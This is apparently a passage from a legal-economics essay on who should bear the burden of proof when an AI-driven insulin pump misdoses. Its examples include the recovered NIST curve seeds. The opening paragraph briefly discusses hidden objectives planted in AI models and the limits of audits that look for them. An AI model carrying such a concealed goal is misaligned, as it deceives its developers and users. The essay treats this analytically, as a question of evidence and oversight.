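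A claim about an AI system's aim can be proved if "aim" means a consistent tendency in the outputs or the target that the developer set in training. Claims about hidden objectives are harder to prove. Auditors with full access have found planted ones, so a challenger might be able to prove that one exists. But a developer could not prove that its model has none by searching and finding nothing, since nobody knows how often such searches miss. For the pump, the dosing records and training documents would probably be more useful to the court than evidence from the neurons.

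## What errors cost, and who can prove most cheaply

If neither side can prove how the pump's model arrived at four units, a court will sometimes blame a model that worked or clear one that didn't, whoever carries the burden of proof. The six views also differ on which of these mistakes is worse and who should pay to avoid them.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model was at fault. C1 is the cost of finding a fault that did not exist, and C2 is the cost of missing one that did. If the court finds a fault, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that finding is (1 − p)C1. If it finds no fault, the expected cost is pC2. Finding a fault is therefore the cheaper choice when pC2 > (1 − p)C1, which rearranges to

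p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

| Cost of the two errors | Find a fault when p exceeds | A setting it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | The patient's claim for money |
| A wrongful finding is nine times worse | 0.9 | A subpostmaster's trial for theft |
| A missed fault is 99 times worse | 0.01 | Holding back a model that might help someone start an epidemic |

The first two thresholds differ because people usually think a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. High stakes alone would not justify the difference because they make both mistakes worse, as Kaplow points out in *Burden of Proof* (2012). If C1 and C2 both rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same.

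In the third setting, a regulator who saw a 30 percent chance that a model could guide an amateur to a dangerous virus would hold the model back. But the choice of 99 largely determines the result, and nobody can measure that number. The number also depends on the remedy. A two-week pause costs a developer far less than a permanent ban, so weaker evidence can justify it.

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, rejects the fixed threshold even for ordinary civil cases. He argues that "more likely than not" should mean comparing the two sides' explanations instead of requiring a probability above 0.5. If a judge compared the patient's explanation with each rival in turn, the patient would win by 45 to 35 against the sensor and by 45 to 20 against the connecting software. This avoids the result in which all three explanations fail because none exceeds 0.5. But it would also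 mean blaming the model when it was probably not at fault. If the two errors are equally harmful, that is the worse choice because it would be wrong more often.

The formula also leaves out who should collect the evidence, because p is what the court believes after the evidence is in. Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) shows with an example that the standard of proof can't determine who should collect it. Suppose a complete log would decide the case, and both sides know its contents and could produce it. Both also expect the court to find for the patient if neither does. If the developer then stays silent, the court can infer that the log is bad for the developer, whether the standard of proof is 1 percent certainty or 99.

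### The cheaper witness

By "burden of proof" Hay and Spier mean roughly the burden of production. In their model, the side that carries it pays to present evidence only when the evidence helps, and the other side presents nothing. A court that wants to keep costs down should therefore put the burden on the challenger when

P(fault) × challenger's cost < P(no fault) × developer's cost

Suppose the log was complete on some other night, and the patient's expert would charge $200,000 to analyse it, while the developer's engineer could do so for $10,000. If a fault is 30 percent likely, the expected cost is $60,000 if the patient has the burden of proof and $7,000 if the developer has it. The patient should have the burden only if the chance of a fault is below about 5 percent. A disclosure order doesn't remove the difference, because Hay and Spier count the cost of searching the other side's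 files, and the patient may have to read all of them, while the developer already knows which ones matter.

Courts already place some burdens of proof on the party who can meet them more easily. In the US Tax Court, the taxpayer generally has to prove the facts about his own finances, even though the government is claiming the money. A debtor who says he has paid must prove it, since producing a receipt is easier than proving that no payment arrived.

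The same reasoning explains why claimants usually carry the burden. Hay and Spier suppose that the claimant's costs of proof are 50 percent higher than the defendant's and that people obey the law 90 percent of the time. The claimant should still carry the burden unless the known facts are more than six times as likely if the defendant broke the law as if he obeyed it. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would therefore shift the burden to the defendant, but an unsuccessful operation alone probably would not.

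They get these results by assuming that the evidence is conclusive, that both sides know what it contains, and that presenting it costs little compared with what is at stake. None of these assumptions fits the night of the seizure well. The readings are missing, and the patient doesn't know what the developer's other records contain. Neither side can prove a complete account of the network's internal procedure, however much it spends, so asking who could prove it more cheaply doesn't help a court.

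Settlements are another difficulty. A developer that would have to spend $10,000 to prove its innocence might pay almost that much to end a worthless claim, and a thousand such claims would cost it nearly $10 million. Hay and Spier mention this danger. In a companion article, Hay accounts for the decision to sue, settlement and the parties' doubts about who is right, and calls these critical to choosing the best rule. The danger is a reason to make the patient show something, such as a dose given while her glucose was falling, before the developer has to spend anything.

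### People who never reach court

The cost formula assumes an accident has already happened. Kaplow objects that a standard of proof also affects what people do long before any dispute, and these effects can matter more than mistakes in the cases that reach court.

Kaplow imagines two groups of people. One group can commit harmful acts, and the other can commit benign acts that a court may mistake for harmful ones. Each person compares the private benefit of acting with the expected penalty. Weaker proof requirements deter more harmful acts but also "chill" more benign ones, because people give up useful activities for fear of being wrongly held liable. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind a small change in the standard would prevent and how much each act matters. Kaplow finds almost no connection between that calculation and whether a particular defendant is more than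 50 percent likely to be liable.

He finds, surprisingly, that a stricter standard can increase the number of innocent people whom courts hold liable. Suppose that under a lenient standard 100 careful developers sell pumps, and courts wrongly hold 10 percent of them liable. A stricter standard lowers that risk to 5 percent, which encourages other careful developers to enter the market and brings the total to 300. The number of wrongful findings rises from 10 to 15, although each developer is safer and patients have more pumps to choose from.

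The analysis changes when the question is whether to allow something in future, as when an agency licenses a drug. The agency isn't judging past conduct, so it can weigh harms and benefits directly, much as a doctor does when deciding whether to operate. Kaplow draws this comparison and finds it absurd to operate on everyone who is more than 50 percent likely to be ill, regardless of what the operation can achieve. The formula C1/(C1 + C2) therefore suits a regulator deciding whether to hold back a model better than a court deciding whether the patient should be paid.

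Kaplow assumes that people respond to expected penalties. He leaves out most other motives, including fear of bad publicity, though he thinks that adding some of them would change little. The more serious objection is that his method could be unfair. A patient who had a seizure might lose despite good evidence because a ruling for her would discourage other companies from making other pumps. The method also needs numbers that he acknowledges are not readily available.

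### Whether ignorance pays

A developer deciding whether to record glucose readings is in the kind of situation Kaplow describes, because it must choose years before anyone sues. Suppose a complete log costs $2 million a year and 100 users a year each claim $1 million. The model is to blame in 30 of those cases, and without a log nobody can prove anything.

| Who must prove what happened | Developer's yearly cost with a complete log | Developer's yearly cost without one |
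|---|---|---|
| The patients | $32 million | Nothing |
| The developer | $32 million | $100 million |

The log costs the developer $32 million and gains it nothing if the patients bear the burden of proof, but saves it $68 million if the developer bears the burden. Real developers have other reasons to keep records, since engineers need them to fix faults and regulators may demand them. The risk of an adverse inference adds little pressure to keep the log, because courts do not usually draw one when a party never recorded the evidence.

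Hay and Spier reach a different conclusion about care in general. Under their assumptions, a sensible legal standard gives a developer enough reason to be careful whichever side has the burden of proof, because the developer pays if and only if it was careless. They don't claim that this holds in practice, and it can't hold if carelessness leaves no evidence.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, goes further and finds that a dispute over one party's conduct has the greatest effect on that conduct when the *other* party carries the burden of proof. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If a careful developer must spend $10,000 proving its care and a careless one pays $1 million, being careful is worth $990,000. If the patient has to prove carelessness and always can, a careful developer spends nothing, so care is worth the full $1 million. But if she can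 prove it only half the time, care is worth $500,000. The last case seems the most realistic when the developer holds the model's records.

Another economic analysis, *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007), allows for imperfect evidence that the parties may distort. It finds that the ordinary civil standard of proof, together with rules excluding some evidence, can give people the right incentives to take care. The same rules can also lead to worse outcomes, and telling courts who has the burden of proof can help avoid them.

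Internal testing is harder to get right than record-keeping. If the patient must prove the fault, a developer that suspects its model mishandles sudden lows has a reason not to study the problem, because the study could give her evidence. If the developer must prove safety, it has to run tests, but it will want good results whether or not they are accurate. A model with only a 5 percent chance of passing any one independent test has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one out of 20, and the company could show the court only a test it passed. It could also route the tests through its lawyers and claim privilege, as Workday successfully did with its bias tests.

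A similar problem arises with repairs in American law. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, partly so that companies will not put off repairs. Extending that protection to internal tests would make candour safer for developers, but it would also take away some of the patient's best evidence. Requiring developers to keep every result and disclose the relevant ones protects her better, but they might then run fewer tests. A developer that also had to prove its model safe could not easily cut back on testing, because it would need the results as evidence.

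### Very little measurement

These arguments are theoretical, and there is little evidence of how developers react when the burden of proof shifts. Kaplow cites research suggesting that fear of liability changes behaviour. In a survey that David Studdert and colleagues published in 2005, 93 percent of Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, though high insurance premiums gave them some reason to exaggerate. In the same year, Daniel Kessler, William Sage and David Becker found that the supply of doctors grew about 3 percent more over three years in states that directly limited malpractice awards. But both studies concern the overall threat of liability, and neither compares a rule that makes the patient prove carelessness with one that makes the doctor prove care.

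Countries are adopting the EU's new directive at different times, but it would still be hard to attribute a change in product design to any one country's law. A manufacturer usually sells the same pump in all of them and is unlikely to keep better logs in one country than in another. The warning signs in Californian cafés do suggest that businesses may meet a new burden in the cheapest way available, which may not be what legislators intended.

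### The seeds of the NIST curves

A well-documented case from cryptography illustrates the problems a missing record can cause. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used to sign data and protect web traffic. A computer derived a constant in each curve by scrambling a starting number called a seed. Outsiders could check that the constant came from the seed, but not where the seed came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation.

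An agency that secretly knew how to break a few rare curves could have tried seed after seed until one produced such a curve. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had grounds for suspicion, because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator. The usual, more innocent story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". But Solinas died in 2023, the colleague who wrote the code could not remember the details, and nobody could find archives.

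In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. To check this, Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The sequence that produced the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, began at 1.52 am Universal Time on 16 August 1997.

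That leaves much less room for cheating. An attack that cryptographers described in 2017 needed about 70 bits of freedom, or roughly 10²¹ possible seeds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits. Valsorda concludes that this rules the attack out. He still can't explain why about half of the seeds that meet the known criteria went unpublished, but his calculation allows for it.

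A short note made in 1997, recording the name of the generator and the starting times, would have let others rerun the generator without trusting the NSA, although checking the curves took far more effort then than the few minutes it takes now. The note would have saved years of amateur searching, some of it for a joke that apparently had nothing to do with the seeds. It would also have saved the prize that Valsorda and others offered, which was worth $36,864 after the winners gave it to charity. Deriving the seeds from the digits of pi would have left even less to argue about.

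The larger benefit is hard to measure. Valsorda believes that speculation damaged confidence in sound systems, but he also reports that practitioners had no serious concerns. In 2015, Koblitz and Menezes argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that the NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness that other experts had missed for so long. So the missing record seems to have done more to raise suspicion than to weaken security.

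Knowing where a number came from doesn't show that the system using it is secure. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. No note about the seeds could have revealed such a weakness. Similarly, a perfect log could prove what the pump's model did at 2.05 without proving that the model is safe.

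On Hay and Spier's reasoning, the NSA should have had to prove where the seeds came from, because in 1997 it could have done so with almost no effort. Imposing that burden in 2023 would have been much less useful, because the people who might have met it were dead or had forgotten, and a finding against the agency would apparently have been wrong. A rule about the burden of proof works best if developers know about it while they can still keep the necessary records. The seeds were a lucky case because the published numbers survived and anyone could test a guess against them. No similar check can recover a glucose reading that neither the pump nor the sensor stored.
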